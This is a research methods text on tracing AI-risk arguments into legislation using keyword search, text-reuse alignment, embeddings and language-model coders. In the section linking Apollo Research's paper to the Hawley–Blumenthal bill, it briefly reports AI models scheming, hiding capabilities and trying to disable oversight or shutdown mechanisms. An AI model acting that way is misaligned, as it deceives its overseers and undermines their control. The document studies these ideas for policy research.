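Researchers should keep every version of a bill, because a phrase in the introduced text may be missing from the version that passed. An "amendment in the nature of a substitute" can replace everything after the opening formula while the bill number stays the same. GovInfo gives each version a code, such as IS for a bill introduced in the Senate, RS for one that a Senate committee has reported and ENR for the final text that both chambers passed. Researchers should also record the version of any dataset they use so that others can repeat their counts. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AGORA Dataset* (2026), for example, had reached version 1.30.0 by 16 June.

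Duplicate texts inflate counts. Authors often post the same essay on LessWrong and the EA Forum, and a senator's bill may have an identical companion in the House. If each bill has two published versions, the same paragraph can appear four times. Deleting the copies would remove evidence of how the text spread, so it is better to give them a shared group number and count each group once.

### What a keyword search misses

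Legislators seldom use the term "instrumental convergence", so a wider search looks for "shutdown", or for "lose", "loss" or "loose" within five words of "control". The five passages below come from Lord Strasburger's January 2026 speech, the June 2025 hearing and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill.

| Passage | "instrumental convergence" | "loss of control" | Wider search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strasburger: "gaining resources, influence and protection from shutdown" | Missed | Missed | Found |
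| Krishnamoorthi: "broken loose from human control" | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Beall: systems "that human beings may lose control of" | Missed | Missed | Found |
| Beall: "measuring loss of control risk" | Missed | Found | Found |
| Bill: "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms" | Missed | Missed | Found |

Of the five, only Strasburger's remark gives the reasoning behind instrumental convergence, and a search for that term misses it. The others describe or define an outcome without saying why a system would seek it. A wide search only supplies candidates, and coders still have to apply the codebook to each. Searching for "instrumental" alone does worse, because it returns Beall telling members that data on AI risks is "instrumental for you". In Congress, "shutdown" also returns many speeches about lapses in government funding.

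Even the one match for "loss of control" turns up only after the file is cleaned. The transcript's lines are numbered, and the number 370 falls between "loss of" and "control risk", so an exact search of the raw text finds nothing. The transcriber also wrote "eminent" where Beall evidently said "imminent". In several places the transcript has a note that a statement or other information "follows", but the next speaker begins immediately, so the missing material has to come from the committee.

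Recall is the share of relevant passages that a search finds. Researchers can estimate it by reading a random sample of the passages the search did not return. Suppose a collection has 1,000 statements and a search returns 40, of which 30 make the argument being traced. The researchers then read 100 of the other 960 and find two more that make it. At that rate the search missed about 19, so its recall is 30 out of 49, or 61 percent. This estimate is imprecise because the sample contained only two relevant statements. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 missed statements to about 68, which puts recall between 31 and 93 percent. Reading everything is more reliable when there are only a few dozen hearings, but with thousands of bills it makes sense to combine a wide search with a large sample of the rest.

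### Published counts of unintended goals

Another way around the keyword problem is to have a language model classify every document by subject. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) used such classifications for 684 proposed and enacted federal documents from AGORA whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. One of its 24 risk categories is AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values. Only 38 of the documents, or 5.6 percent, mention this risk.

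| Risk | Documents that mention it | With detailed measures |
|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 73 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 40 |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 64 | 16 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Risks from several AI systems interacting | 9 | 1 |
| AI welfare and rights | 0 | 0 |

The category behind these figures covers any system that acts against its designers' or users' goals, whether or not it seeks power, so the figures do not show how often the argument for instrumental convergence appears. The scoring guide also bases its top score on how detailed the rules are, not the reasoning. A bill requiring elaborate shutdown tests could reach that score without giving any reason for them, while a careful explanation with no rule attached would count as minimal coverage.

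The number 38 is uncertain as well. The underlying project chose its classifier, Claude Sonnet 4.5, after a small trial, which CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* describes as a comparison of five language models with six human reviewers on six documents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the project, warns that the classifications tend to overstate coverage where a text contains governance language. An earlier page, the Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, told readers to disregard the result for "governance failure" because the model had misapplied that category. Errors matter most for rare subjects. If the model wrongly flagged 1 percent of the documents that never mention unintended goals, that would account for six or seven of the 38. AGORA's exclusion of bills that discuss AI only in their findings has the opposite effect, making the count too low.

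The figure of 38 counts documents rather than laws, because AGORA splits large acts into separate documents. Hung and colleagues also give a short section the same weight as a major executive order. Still, even if the true figure were twice as high, the subject would appear in only about one in nine federal AI documents. The period covered ends before the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act and the FRONTIER Act, so the share may have changed since.

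### What no public collection holds

No public collection holds the drafts that staff exchange before a bill is introduced, the private briefings they receive or their phone calls. Some hearings have no published transcript. These gaps favor people who work in public. Suppose a senator's aide hears the same argument from five people, four by phone and one as a witness at a hearing. Only the witness is on record, so the witness will get all the credit, even if a caller supplied the wording months earlier. Campaign groups that publish their briefings will look more influential than company lobbyists who don't.

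Interviews can fill some of the gaps. It helps to ask an aide where a phrase came from before showing them the suspected source, because seeing it first can create a false memory. Campaigners gain from claiming influence and legislators like to appear independent, so both have reasons to distort their answers. A dated email or draft is better evidence than either account.

Federal lobbying disclosures list the client, the issue, often the bill, and the chamber or agency that the lobbyist contacted. They don't list which members the lobbyist contacted or what the lobbyist said, so they can show that a company lobbied on a bill in a given quarter but can't link the company to a particular sentence.

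Records requests can obtain more from the executive branch than from the legislature. The Freedom of Information Act covers federal agencies but not Congress. A request to the Commerce Department might produce an email in which congressional staff sought comments on a draft, although agencies can withhold many records of their internal deliberations. Britain's equivalent law covers government departments and the two Houses as institutions, but not individual MPs and peers.

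For each suspected route, the notes should distinguish records that somebody searched without success from those nobody could obtain. If a full set of a committee's emails contains no mention of a LessWrong post, that counts against the post as a source. Its absence from a public hearing transcript is only weak evidence, because staff who had read the post would have had no reason to name it there.

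## Finding copied wording

A keyword search helps only when the researcher already knows which phrase to look for. Text reuse detection, like a plagiarism checker, looks for any wording in two documents that is similar enough to suggest copying or a common source. The simplest tools find only exact duplicates. The tracking site that hosts Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 2604* (2025) links two bills only where a whole section matches word for word. This catches identical companion bills in the House and Senate but misses sections that differ by even one word.

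### Searching seven billion pairs

Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014), in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, developed a more tolerant method to trace the origins of Obamacare, the 906-page health care law. The law's bill number was little help because the bill had begun as six pages on mortgages for service members, and the Senate replaced the whole text. So they compared the law with every version of every bill from the Congress of 2009–10, 28,891 texts in all.

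First they split the bills into sections, because drafters try to put a single proposal in each. This produced 119,704 different sections and 7.2 billion possible pairs, far too many to compare closely.

To shorten the list, they indexed every ten-word sequence that appeared more than once. They ignored sequences that appeared over 100 times, assuming that text this common had little to do with any particular policy. Then they kept only pairs of sections that shared at least five sequences. A single shared run of 14 words is enough, because it contains five overlapping ten-word sequences. About 1.6 million pairs remained.

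They scored those pairs by sequence alignment, which lines up two texts to measure their shared wording and is unrelated to AI alignment. They used the Smith–Waterman algorithm, which comes from genetics. It finds the best-matching stretches and ignores the rest, so two long sections can score highly even if they share only one paragraph. Each matching character adds 2 points and each mismatch subtracts 1. Where one text has extra words, the algorithm can leave a gap in the other, which subtracts 5 points plus half a point per character.

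The algorithm fills in a grid, with one text along the top and the other down the side. Each cell holds the best score of any alignment that ends at that pair of characters:

*H(i, j)* = the largest of 0, *H(i−1, j−1)* + *W*, *E(i, j)* and *F(i, j)*

Here *W* is +2 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, and *E* and *F* are the best scores for alignments that end with a gap in one text or the other. The zero lets the algorithm abandon a poor alignment and start again. The best match ends at the highest number in the grid, and the algorithm works backwards from there to find the beginning.

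A high alignment score shows only that two passages look alike, so Wilkerson and colleagues read 3,400 of the matches involving the health care law and sorted them into six groups, from clear cases of a shared policy idea to incomprehensible fragments. Only about 16 percent contained a shared policy idea. The largest group was boilerplate, standard language such as instructions to set up a commission or write a report. The researchers trained one program to recognize boilerplate and a second to predict, from the score alone, which of the remaining matches shared a policy idea. A score of 1,046 best separated the matches that did from those that didn't.

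On matches held back for testing, this procedure found 97 percent of the shared ideas, but only 65 percent of the matches it flagged were genuine. Most of the errors were boilerplate that the first program had missed, so the team labelled another 2,000 examples to improve that program. The 97 percent figure covers only matches that passed the ten-word filter and ranked in the upper half by the share of a section they covered. The number of shared ideas the filter removed is unknown.

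With the improved procedure, 312 of the law's 432 substantive sections matched sections of 204 earlier bills, only four of which had become law. One of the 204 bills, on break time for nursing mothers, had died in committee. Its House sponsor later wrote that the law's provision had come from her bill, and her account provides outside confirmation that a score can't. Roughly a quarter of the matching bills had Republican sponsors, although every Republican in Congress opposed the law.

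They kept only matches that contained "shall", "may", "must" or "is amended", because they were looking for grants of legal power, which almost always include one of those terms. A researcher tracing arguments from a paper or forum post should drop that rule, because definitions and findings often contain none of those terms.

### State bills and hearing testimony

Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018), in *Text as Policy*, used the same algorithm on about 500,000 bills from state legislatures. They considered the ten-word filter too strict because different states format similar laws differently. They had a search engine pick the 500 bills with the vocabulary most similar to each bill's, and then aligned the bill with those 500. This gave about 225 million matches, with a median score of 18. They scored whole words instead of characters, so their scores are not comparable with the 1,046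 threshold.

They tested the scores in three ways. As expected, states that had often followed each other's policies in the past also shared more text. The highest-scoring pairs of bills tended to have sponsors with similar politics. The most direct test used the National Conference of State Legislatures' lists of bills by subject. Pairs that scored above 100 were very likely to be on the same list, but most pairs on the same list scored lower. On a combined measure of precision and recall, where 1 would be perfect, alignment reached 0.17, a comparison of vocabulary that ignored word order reached 0.15, and guessing would have reached 0.06. A high score is therefore good evidence that two bills propose similar things, but a low score is very weak evidence that they differ.

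In *Using Ideas As My Maps*, a Duke University dissertation, Lerner (2017) studied a problem closer to tracing an argument into law. He compared about 12,000 speeches from congressional hearings with sections of the Dodd–Frank Act, the 2010 overhaul of financial regulation. He used plagiarism software that looked for at least five shared words in a row and allowed for near matches, then removed agency names and common phrases from the matches by hand.

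Speeches on complex subjects shared more text with the bill. An academic's speech had about 1.7 times the odds of matching at least one section, other things being equal, and speakers who lived around Washington matched about twice as many sections as others. Campaign donations made no clear difference. Lerner interprets this as Congress relying on experts where it lacks knowledge itself. But drafts of the bill were public during the hearings, so a witness who quoted a draft could look like its source. Comparing each speech with the draft that existed that day would help to distinguish witnesses who influenced the bill from those who quoted it.

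Lerner's main example is Bill Foster's proposal for a three-digit credit rating, with each digit showing the risk of default under a different level of market stress. The bill describes nearly the same scheme. The match is convincing, but Foster had entered the House in 2008, so it may show a lawmaker promoting his own idea rather than a witness persuading Congress.

### Two definitions of superintelligence

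The Hawley–Blumenthal bill of September 2025, S. 2938, defines artificial superintelligence, as does a plan that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a year later. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders' office on 3 September 2026, described the Sanders–Casar bill as "forthcoming", and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that its full text was not yet out. The public had only a summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

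Once punctuation is removed, the summary and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill share two runs of nine words:

- "that exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit"
- "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across"

A search that starts from ten shared words misses both runs. A search that starts from five finds them easily, because each run contains five sequences of that length. Wilkerson and colleagues also tried five-word sequences, which made no difference to their validation results, but they were looking for whole provisions rather than single sentences.

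The alignment around "match or exceed" can be scored by hand with their weights, counting spaces as characters:

| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Sanders–Casar summary | Points |
|---|---|---|
| "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across" | the same | 68 matching characters: +136 |
| "most" | "a broad range of" | 4 mismatches and a gap of 12: −15 |
| "domains or tasks" | the same | 17 matching characters: +34 |
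| | **Total** | **155** |

The gap subtracts 5 points plus 12 half-points, or 11, and the four mismatches subtract another 4, for a total of 15. The last three words add more than that, so the algorithm extends the alignment past the change instead of stopping at "across". The passage around "can easily be modified" scores about 200 by the same method. In the bill, roughly 350 characters of other text separate the two passages. Joining them would subtract about 180 points and add 155, so the algorithm leaves them separate.

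Both scores are far below the threshold of 1,046, which requires at least 523 matching characters, or about 85 words. This part of the summary's definition has only about 200 characters, so even a perfect copy would have failed. The threshold was designed for whole sections of a bill, so anyone tracing definitions needs a separate one, set with short examples.

The changed wording matters more than the score. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill counts a system as superintelligent only if it can operate on its own for long periods in pursuit of broad objectives, can match or exceed people across most domains or tasks, and may be able to modify itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control. Under the summary, a system qualifies if it can either match people across "a broad range of domains or tasks" or plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

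A system that answers questions as well as experts in most fields, but never acts unprompted and cannot alter itself, would count as superintelligent under the summary but not under the Hawley–Blumenthal definition. "A broad range" may also be easier to satisfy than "most", because a system that equalled people at 40 tasks out of 100 might meet only the first description.

The legal consequences differ too. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would have the Energy Department study whether systems could become superintelligent and propose ways to respond, including nationalization. Sanders and Casar would ban such systems, with prison terms of up to 20 years. A loose definition could therefore do more harm in the ban, where it could determine who goes to prison, than in the research program, where it might waste some effort.

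Sanders and Casar unveiled the bill itself on 23 September, and it may have dropped the "broad range" wording. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) paraphrases the bill's test as beating human performance in "most domains or tasks", as in the Hawley–Blumenthal definition. If the rest of the sentence stayed the same, the run of shared words would grow from nine to 13. It would then contain four ten-word sequences, one fewer than the five required by Wilkerson and colleagues' filter.

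Other parts also changed between the summary and the bill. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports a test covering the "destruction or disempowerment" of humanity, where the summary had only disempowerment. The ability of a system to modify its own functions moved out of the definition of superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists it as one of several "precursor characteristics" that the bill would also ban. News reports can reveal such a move, but they aren't exact enough for counting shared words. For example, Cappelletti writes that a superintelligent system "exceeds" human ability, while the summary also covers one that only matches it. Only the bill's text can show whether the sponsors or the reporter made that change.

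### Looking for an earlier source

Two texts that share wording may both have taken it from a third. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly as one that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" high performance at dangerous tasks, such as helping a system to evade "human control or oversight". The Hawley–Blumenthal definition of superintelligence echoes both phrases, ending with systems that could circumvent "human control or oversight". Its drafters probably took the wording from the order, either directly or through another bill that had copied it.

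The Sanders–Casar summary and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill both have "can easily be modified", while the order has "could be easily modified". Scholars who trace how old manuscripts descend from each other rely on such details, because two copyists are more likely to inherit the same change than to make it independently. The shared wording suggests that the summary is closer to the bill than to the order. It doesn't prove that either was copied from the other, since both could have taken the change from a third text.

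Parts of the other nine-word run are much older. In written testimony to the Senate, Russell (2023) described the goal of AI research as machines that "match or exceed human capabilities in every relevant dimension". Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, wrote that AI systems were beginning to "match and exceed" people's capabilities across many cognitive domains. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill also uses "match or exceed" in a separate provision on how rigorous its safety tests should be. The phrase is stock wording and deserves almost no weight as evidence of copying. "Human cognitive performance and capabilities" is more distinctive, partly because "performance and capabilities" is slightly redundant and a drafter starting afresh might have chosen one or the other.

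### From a paper on scheming to a bill

The same Hawley–Blumenthal bill contains a phrase that probably came from a research paper. In December 2024 Apollo Research, a British group that tests AI systems for deception, published *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*. Its abstract raised the concern that AI agents "might covertly pursue misaligned goals, hiding their true capabilities and objectives", and called this scheming. The bill, introduced nine months later, defines "scheming behavior" as behavior to deceive human designers or operators, including by "hiding its true capabilities and objectives".

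Only four words in a row match, "true capabilities and objectives", because "their" became "its", so an exact search for five words would find nothing. The resemblance is much stronger in context, because both texts attach the phrase to the unusual term "scheming" and then give a second example. The abstract reports that models "attempt to disable their oversight mechanisms", and the bill lists "attempting to subvert oversight mechanisms or shutdown mechanisms". The word "scheming" alone would be weaker evidence, because Carlsmith had used it in the title of a 2023 report.

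The bill's definition omits the misaligned goal, which was the reason for the worry. Apollo's researchers were describing systems that hide things to pursue aims their developers did not intend, while the bill would cover any behavior to deceive designers or operators. Suppose a company tells its customer-service system to conceal some of its abilities from the shop that operates it. The system would be deceiving an operator because its maker told it to, which fits the bill's definition but not the abstract's. The bill does mention goals "different from those intended" by designers or operators, but that phrase is in its definition of loss of control.

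Even a firm match between the abstract and the bill would not show that anyone in the Senate had read the paper. A staff member could have found the sentence in a news story, a campaign group's briefing or another paper that quoted it.

### Why a short phrase can count for more

The same bill has a much longer match that is nearly worthless as evidence that wording reached the bill from research. In the bill's definition of artificial intelligence, a system can "abstract such perceptions into models through analysis in an automated manner". All 11 words come from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, whose definition Congress and the states have reused many times. With Wilkerson and colleagues' weights, this passage scores 154, compared with only 71 for the scheming phrase.

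A match is stronger evidence of copying when it would be unlikely without copying from the suspected source. Suppose 40 percent of AI bills would contain the 2020 definition even if their drafters had not copied it from a particular earlier bill. A bill is then at most 2.5 times as likely to contain the definition if its drafters copied from that earlier bill as if they did not. If only one in 1,000 comparable documents would contain the scheming phrase without any connection to Apollo's paper, the phrase is up to 1,000 times as likely to appear when there is a connection. These figures are illustrative, but a researcher can estimate the real ones by counting how often each phrase appears in papers, news reports and company policies published before the bill.

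Linder and colleagues adjusted their scores in a similar way. They compared the vocabulary of each match with that of 1,000 random other matches and reduced its score in proportion to the average similarity. A long match that scored 300 but was 80 percent similar to the others on average would drop to 60. A short match that scored 80 and was 10 percent similar would rank higher, at 72. This method let them avoid labelling boilerplate by hand, but they did not test whether it worked better than a trained classifier.

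A rare shared phrase is less persuasive when it comes from a very large search. A program that compares 1.6 million pairs should find one or two one-in-a-million coincidences. A phrase that somebody had reason to suspect before the search is therefore stronger evidence than one picked from the top of a long list of matches. For a match from such a list, the researcher can look for evidence that was not used to find it, such as a second shared phrase or a similar order of examples.

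### False matches

Boilerplate is the most common source of false matches and the easiest to correct for. The opening formula of every federal bill, for example, contains the same string of more than ten words. Removing frequent phrases eliminates most of these matches, but a fixed list of phrases will go out of date. A definition of "frontier model" might be distinctive in the first bill that uses it and standard two years later, so researchers should measure how common a phrase was when the later of the two documents being compared appeared.

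Two texts can also share wording because both used a standard professional term. The "classified test and evaluation program" that Beall proposed to the House resembles the "classified testing and evaluation" in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, but "test and evaluation" is a standard term in the American military, where both Beall and the drafters could have found it. The word "classified" and the application to AI are some evidence of a closer link, but the phrase is still less distinctive than the one from Apollo's abstract.

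The order in which two texts were published can also be misleading. Wilkerson and colleagues point out that most laws are published in some form months or years before they pass, so a bill that looks like a law's source may have borrowed from an early version of it. They could partly avoid this problem for the health care law because the Senate inserted its text so late. For other laws, they recommend looking only at what changed after introduction and checking whether the new wording had appeared elsewhere first.

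When legislators use language models to write speeches, comparing the wording can mislead researchers in two opposite ways. Two members who have never read each other's work may ask a chatbot for remarks on AI risk and get some of the same sentences. This would look like copying, although the members share only a chatbot and its training text. But a member's office can also paste a campaign group's briefing into a chatbot and ask for a fresh version. The speech would then take its argument from the briefing without matching its wording, so researchers can't treat a lack of shared wording in recent speeches as evidence of independence.

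One way to check a suspicious phrase is to give several language models the speech's topic, without the speech or its suspected source, and ask for many drafts. If the phrase appears in 12 of 40 drafts, finding it in the speech is weak evidence of copying, because it is at most about three times as likely to appear with copying as without it. If it appears in none of the 40, the true rate could still be as high as about 7 percent, and ruling out a rate above 1 percent would take about 300 drafts without the phrase. The models should also predate the speech, because a newer model may have learned the phrase from the speech or from news reports about it, which would make a distinctive phrase look common.

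A researcher will find it harder to establish whether the office used a model at all. Programs for detecting machine-written text can miss it or flag human writing, and formal political prose is full of set phrases that people used long before chatbots existed. Dated drafts or a direct answer from the speechwriter are more reliable. Where neither exists, a researcher can give more weight to matches between documents from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Almost all the AI bills discussed here came later, so for most of them possible machine-written text remains an unmeasured source of error.

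## Finding the same argument in different words

To find a reworded argument, such as Lord Strasburger's version of instrumental convergence, a researcher needs a method that compares meanings instead of exact wording. Four invented sentences show how hard this is:

- **A.** "An AI system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off."
- **B.** "Whatever job you give it, a machine can't finish once somebody pulls the plug."
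- **C.** "An AI system with almost any goal has no reason to avoid being switched off."
- **D.** "Developers must test whether people can switch an AI system off."

B gives the reasoning behind A in different words. C denies A, and D is about the same subject but makes no argument about what the system would do. A good method would match A with B but not with C or D.

### Word lists, topics and embeddings

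In text analysis, a dictionary is a list of words whose presence counts as evidence for a category. One that contains "switched off" finds A and C but misses B. A longer list would catch B, along with many irrelevant passages. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched the opinion pages of Swedish newspapers for "AI" and its long forms. They found 318 articles, but only 74 were about AI. One advantage of dictionaries is that anyone can see why a passage matched.

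Topic models group texts by the words or meanings that tend to occur together, without categories chosen in advance. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) built topic models from millions of newspaper articles and social media posts about AI, then asked AI professionals about the topics in 57 interviews. Somebody has to read the texts to know what a topic means. A study of LessWrong, described below, found a topic marked by the words "language", "llm" (large language model) and "actor". The researchers expected posts about language models acting on their own, but "actor" usually meant a human "bad actor" who misuses a model. Anyone who relied on the word list would have mistaken misuse for loss of control. A topic model would probably put A, C and D together, since all three are about switching off AI systems.

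An embedding is a list of numbers representing a passage, so that passages with similar meanings lie close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the two lists as vectors, so only their direction counts. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same for short lists such as (3, 4) and (4, 3). The top is 12 + 12 = 24 and the bottom is 5 × 5 = 25, which gives 0.96. Two lists that point the same way score 1, and two at right angles score 0.

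Embeddings can connect A with B although they share hardly any words. But C differs from A by little more than the word "no", so it may well score closer to A than B does. For the same reason, a search for passages similar to Bostrom's argument will also return Thorstad's criticism of it. Similarity scores help find candidates, but they don't show whether a speaker accepts an argument, rejects it or only mentions its subject.

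### Trained classifiers and argument mining

A trained classifier learns categories from passages that people have labelled. It can learn to separate A from C if the examples include enough denials. With plenty of examples, this can work much better than asking a general-purpose model. *JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) compared how well several systems identified reports of conflict among BBC news articles. ConfliBERT, a model trained specifically on conflict texts, scored 0.68 on a combined measure of precision and recall. Llama 3.1, a general language model, and JEV, a commercial model that returns only probabilities, both scored 0.32.

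News about conflict is plentiful, but a whole Congress may produce only a few dozen statements of the argument for instrumental convergence, too few to train a classifier and then test it on fresh examples. Forum posts would provide more training data, but a classifier trained on phrases like "paperclip maximiser" may not recognize the same argument when a legislator says "pulls the plug".

Argument mining programs come closer to what a premise table needs. They divide a text into claims and reasons, then try to identify which reasons support or attack which claims. They work best when the text contains words such as "because" and "therefore". In B, the speaker gives a reason and leaves the audience to conclude that the machine would resist, so a program might find a claim with no argument attached. Politicians often speak this way, and the codebook has an "implied" code for such cases.

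### Abstract and tangible risk on LessWrong

The LessWrong researchers used embeddings to measure how the forum's discussion of AI risk changed after ChatGPT's release. They collected posts tagged "ai-risk" or "alignment" from the year before and the year after the release, and classified 884 of them.

The researchers first read a small selection of posts closely and found two ways of writing about risk. "Abstract" posts were about future threats from AI systems themselves, including instrumental convergence. "Tangible" posts were about harm that people could do with existing systems, such as using a chatbot to write malware. The researchers then wrote 32 example sentences for each category. One abstract example described nanobots taking apart all matter on Earth to make paperclips, and one tangible example described people tricking ChatGPT into producing harmful content.

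They compared each post with the examples by cosine similarity, splitting long posts into chunks and averaging the results. Each category's score was:

score = 0.7 × similarity to the closest example + 0.3 × average similarity to all 32

Each post went into only one category, the one with the higher score, even if it discussed both kinds of risk. Suppose a post's closest abstract example scores 0.50 and the abstract average is 0.20, while the corresponding tangible figures are 0.40 and 0.30. The abstract score is 0.35 + 0.06 = 0.41 and the tangible score is 0.28 + 0.09 = 0.37, so the post counts as abstract.

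To test the classifier, three people independently labelled 40 posts. They agreed with each other 80.1 percent of the time, with a kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.615, and then settled on a final label for each post. The classifier matched 85 percent of those final labels. In early trials of two simpler methods, a dictionary left about 60 percent of posts unclassified, and FLAN-T5, an older language model, mislabelled most posts.

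By this measure, the share of tangible posts rose from 28.5 percent in the year before ChatGPT to 39.5 percent in the year after. In a more cautious version, the researchers kept only posts with a winning score of at least 0.35, 55 percent of the total, and measured how far each leaned towards one category. The shift was 0.41 standard deviations. A similar comparison around the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 gave 0.29, but that result was no longer statistically significant under a stricter cut-off.

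### How firm is the shift?

The classifier labeled 34 of 40 posts correctly, an accuracy of 85 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 71 to 93 percent. The researchers point out that this accuracy was higher than the coders' 80.1 percent, but the classifier's figure measures agreement with the group's final labels, while the coders' figure measures agreement between individuals. If the final labels followed the majority, each coder would have matched about 90 percent of them, slightly more than the classifier did.

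Errors also distort the percentages. The Rogan–Gladen correction, a formula from epidemiology, can adjust for this using the classifier's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is another name for recall, and specificity is the share of passages outside the category that the classifier correctly leaves out.

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If sensitivity and specificity were both 85 percent throughout, the true share of tangible posts rose from about 19 to 35 percent, a shift of about 16 points instead of the uncorrected 11. The shift would be about 13 points if both were 93 percent, and 22 if both were 75 percent.

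This correction assumes that the classifier made the same kinds of errors in both years, but the arrival of ChatGPT may have changed them. At least one tangible example named ChatGPT, which nobody could have mentioned before it existed. Afterwards, even a post about a future superintelligence might mention ChatGPT in passing and so look more tangible. Suppose 30 percent of posts were truly tangible in both years and the classifier found 80 percent of them each time. If it wrongly labelled 6 percent of abstract posts as tangible in the first year and 22 percent in the second, those errors alone would produce the entire rise. Forty posts spread over two years and two categories are too few to rule this out. The cautious version has the same problem, because a post can get a high score for the wrong reason.

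Error rates change in practice. Denney and DiGiuseppe asked GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, whether tweets were relevant to content moderation. It classified 91.1 percent of the tweets in their 2021 sample correctly, but only 84.2 percent in their 2023 sample. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines language models that grade other models' answers. In one comparison, applying a single correction to two models reversed the apparent difference between them.

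The direction of the LessWrong shift is still plausible, since the forum's writers had a powerful new system to discuss. If the shift is real, the forum's concerns were changing just as legislators began to pay attention. A witness who warned in 2023 about criminals misusing chatbots may have been passing on the forum's concerns at the time quite accurately, but the testimony would look like a distortion if compared only with Bostrom's 2012 paper. A premise table should therefore include source texts from around the date of each political document as well as the founding papers.

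About 60 percent of posts still counted as abstract after ChatGPT, so the older arguments persisted. The number of abstract posts may even have grown. The study's test statistic implies that one year had about 280 posts and the other about 600. If the larger number belongs to the year after ChatGPT, as seems likely, abstract posts rose from about 200 to 365 while their share fell.

### When the argument is rare

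Both categories were common on LessWrong, but the argument for instrumental convergence is rare in legislatures. Even a fairly accurate classifier that searches for it there will return mostly false positives.

Suppose a researcher has 10,000 passages from hearings and 100 of them make the argument. A classifier with 90 percent sensitivity finds 90 of the 100. With 95 percent specificity, it also wrongly flags 5 percent of the other 9,900 passages, which is 495. Only 90 of the 585 flagged passages make the argument, a precision of 15 percent. The classifier's overall accuracy is still about 95 percent, though a program that flagged nothing would reach 99 percent.

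The correction formula gives the right total of 100 if the researcher knows both error rates exactly. But if specificity is 94 percent and the researcher believes it is 95, the classifier flags 684 passages and the corrected total is 216, more than double the right answer. Measuring specificity to within a percentage point would take about 1,800 hand-coded passages.

As with a keyword search, the researcher can save work by reading all 585 flagged passages and a random sample of the rest. If they read 1,000 of the 9,415 unflagged passages and find one more genuine case, the estimated total is about 99 genuine cases, with a range of roughly 91 to 142. This estimate is still imprecise, but it is much closer to the true total than the raw count of 585.

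In *Counting the Uncounted*, Rafe and Das (2026) used a similar design to find mentions of pregnancy in 5,018,079 Texas police reports on car crashes. A keyword screen selected 6,840 reports, and a model confirmed 5,333 of them. The model also checked about 500,000 of the remaining reports, and people classified a sample of the reports it had checked without seeing its answers. The corrected total was 5,467. Pregnancy appeared in about one report in 900 overall but in more than three quarters of those the screen selected, so false positives were no longer a serious problem. But police officers mention pregnancy in a few predictable words, so a keyword screen for instrumental convergence is unlikely to work as well.

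### Language models as coders

A researcher can also ask a language model to code a passage using the codebook. Unlike the other methods, a capable model can often both tell A from C and supply the conclusion that B leaves unstated. Denney and DiGiuseppe put the price of GPT-6 Luna at 1.7 cents per 1,000 tweets. At that rate, checking 10,000 passages against each of the codebook's 12 premises would cost about $2, although passages longer than tweets would cost more.

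In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) coded 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and had 13 language models code the same texts with the same instructions. On the seven tasks where the human coders agreed most, their average score was 0.61 on Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement beyond chance. Agreement between models and people ranged from 0.47 to 0.64, excluding the oldest model. Where people agreed poorly, at 0.28, the models did no better than 0.44. The models also tended to disagree with each other on the texts that divided the human coders.

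Clearer instructions helped both human coders and models. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote one codebook with more explicit rules, agreement among the human coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models did almost as well, but two small models got worse. The three human coders had no training or practice on these tasks, so an experienced team would set a higher standard. Still, the results suggest that a vague definition of "implied" would cause more trouble than the choice between two recent models.

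The published test closest to matching reworded arguments is in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, a 2026 study of reviews of scientific papers. In it, GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of points made by reviewers were similar. It recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and correctly rejected 91 of 94 others. Those are good results, but when comparing forum posts with speeches, it could easily happen that only one pair in 100 is a true match. At that rate, only about 22 percent of the pairs the model flagged would be genuine.

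Small changes to a model's instructions, or prompt, can also affect its accuracy. In *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) wrote 20 prompts with the same meaning and had GPT-4o mini, a small older model, sort questions by the kind of answer they called for. Its accuracy ranged from 55 to 81 percent depending on the prompt. Taking the majority answer from ten prompts made the results much steadier and more accurate on average, at ten times the cost.

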